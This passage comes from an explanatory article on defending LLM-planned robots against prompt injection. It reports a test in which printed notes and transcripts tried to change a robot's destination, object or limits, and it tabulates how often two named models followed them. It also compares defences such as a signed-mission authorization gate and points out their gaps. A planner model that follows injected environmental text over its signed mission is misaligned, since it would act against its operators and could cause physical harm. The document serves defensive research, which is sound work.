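Chepuri and Srivastava prove a bound on how often an attacker can get past the authorization gate:

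P(bypass) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)

An unauthorized action could get past the gate if someone forged a mission, or if the gate accepted an action that a genuine mission doesn't authorize. Forging a mission would take either a forged signature or a hash collision, which would let two different missions share one signature. With modern cryptography, the probability of each is negligible. The proof rules out the second route by assuming that the gate's code correctly decides whether an action is in Π_M(s, t). It therefore shows that text on a wall can't produce a valid operator's signature, but not that the software can tell Station 101 from Station 103.

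### The test with 240 attacks

Chepuri and Srivastava attacked two small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, to find out whether real planners propose unauthorized actions. Each planner received a mission and an untrusted observation, such as a printed note or a speech transcript, intended to change the mission. Half the attacks used fixed templates. In the other half, a second copy of the model revised the text in response to the planner's answer. The table shows how many times out of ten the planner followed each type of attack.

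| Attempted change | Claude, fixed | Claude, adaptive | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal, such as another station | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Different object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Larger area | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Additional capability, such as recording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher numerical limit | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Observation posing as a mission update | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
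| Total out of 60 | 11 | 12 | 50 | 36 |

The planners followed the attacker in 109 of 240 trials (45.4%), and the authorization gate rejected all 109 actions. Claude resisted nearly every attempt to change the goal but replaced the object in 17 of 20 trials, so a hospital that tested it only with false destinations would have badly overestimated its resistance. Adaptive attacks were less effective than the templates against Qwen, perhaps because Qwen also rewrote the attacks.

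The perfect rejection rate is less informative than it looks because the gate is deterministic and many trials repeated the same comparison between a proposed value and a signed one. A hundred correct rejections of the wrong station mostly confirm that this comparison works.

The researchers also built 11 unauthorized actions by hand, deliberately making them physically safe. A safety gate alone accepted all 11. Because the actions were chosen to be safe, this result illustrates the difference between safety and authorization but doesn't measure how often it matters. With both gates, the system blocked all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions. Seven are too few to rule out a false-rejection rate as high as about 35%, and Progent's results show why that rate matters.

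The test used no robot or simulator and stopped at the proposed action, so it couldn't show whether a robot would recover after a rejection or how long the checks would take while it was moving. The researchers plan to add a simulator and ROS 2.

An early failure shows how much the design depends on the mission policy. The policy was supposed to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but it omitted the battery condition. An attack caused the planner to choose returning to base, and the gate accepted the action because the policy allowed it. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. The perfect score is for the corrected system.

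The gate depends just as much on perception. If the robot's position estimate is Station 101 while the robot is standing at Station 103, the gate will approve the wrong delivery. If a misleading label makes the arm pick up another package, the proposed action still names P₁, so the gate, like the plan checkers, will miss the error.

### If Station 101 really has closed

The notice might be genuine, but AuthGuard-R lets only someone with authority change the destination. The gate rejects putting the package down at Station 103 and returns a reason, and the robot can ask the operator for a decision. If the operator agrees to the change, the system creates a new version of the mission with a new signature and marks the old one as superseded. The action is then in Π_M(s, t), so the gate accepts it.

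The same procedure applies when an operator changes their mind. For riskier changes, such as entering a restricted area, the design can also require a supervisor's approval. Chepuri and Srivastava propose testing each change twice, once unsigned and once signed, to check that the gate blocks only the unsigned version. They don't report whether any of the seven legitimate actions was a signed change.

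An operator could also authorize an alternative in advance, such as Station 103 if Station 101 is closed. This avoids a delay, but the robot then needs a trustworthy way to confirm that Station 101 is closed. If it accepts the printed notice as proof, the notice can again change where the robot goes.

Asking a person is also risky, because the robot's question may repeat the attacker's claim. A busy operator might approve Station 103 without checking. The signature would then prove who made the decision but not that the station had closed. The robot already records the source of each value, so it could say in its question that the claim came from a printed notice. Nobody has tested whether that would make operators more careful.

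If the robot stops to wait for the operator, and the answer comes at 14:35 when the mission expired at 14:30, the gate will reject even a delivery to Station 101. This is another reason for the robot to keep going to Station 101, which the original mission still permits, until the operator answers.

A robot should respond to some signs even if they carry no signature. With AuthGuard-R, the robot can obey a "Do Not Enter" sign, because the gate limits what the planner may do but never forces it to proceed. Text in the environment can therefore make the robot do less than its mission allows, but not more. This rule is sensible for warnings, but it leaves the robot open to false ones. The gate only checks proposed actions, so it cannot help if a false warning leads the planner to propose none. None of the six types of attack in the test tried to stop or delay the robot.

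If the gate itself fails, the robot must not carry out the planner's raw commands. The design always allows the robot a small set of actions, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help.

### Which defences transfer to robots

The table compares the main defences by whether they would still work if the agent moved physical objects. Most of the verdicts are inferences, because researchers have tested few of these defences on robots.

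| Defence | Transfer | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking tools that the job never needs (Progent) | Intact | Code can refuse video recording whatever the planner has read | Near-zero success for tool-switching attacks in the software test by Wang and colleagues; no robot test |
| Signed permission for each destination, object and region (AuthGuard-R) | Intact for named actions, if perception and the mission are correct | The gate compares values and doesn't have to judge text | 109 of 109 unauthorized proposals rejected by Chepuri and Srivastava; no robot or simulator |
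| Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data (CaMeL) | In part | It suits routine jobs, but unforeseen failures require a new plan | Inference from the design and from the formal models by Dongol |
| Integrity labels (FIDES) | In part | Labels on single fields work, but one label for the whole context would block nearly everything | Inference from the design |
| Filtering injected text | In part | Filters can catch commands but not plausible false facts | Simulated wheeled robot, where 10.2% of disguised attacks still succeeded |
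| Training the planner to rank sources | In part | It helps against commands, but a robot must act on some of the text and facts it receives | Software benchmarks; planners in robot simulators still accepted false facts |
| Deleting poisoned data | In part | Skills made from the data may remain, and deletion can't reverse physical damage | Small software test, where harmful skills outlasted the deleted records |
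| Asking the user to approve every call | Not at all for long tasks | Users would stop reading the requests | Inference from Thea, which took 13 turns to fetch one drink |
| Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read | Not at all for tools the job needs | The camera supplies untrusted data from the first frame | Formal proof for software by Dongol; inference for robots |
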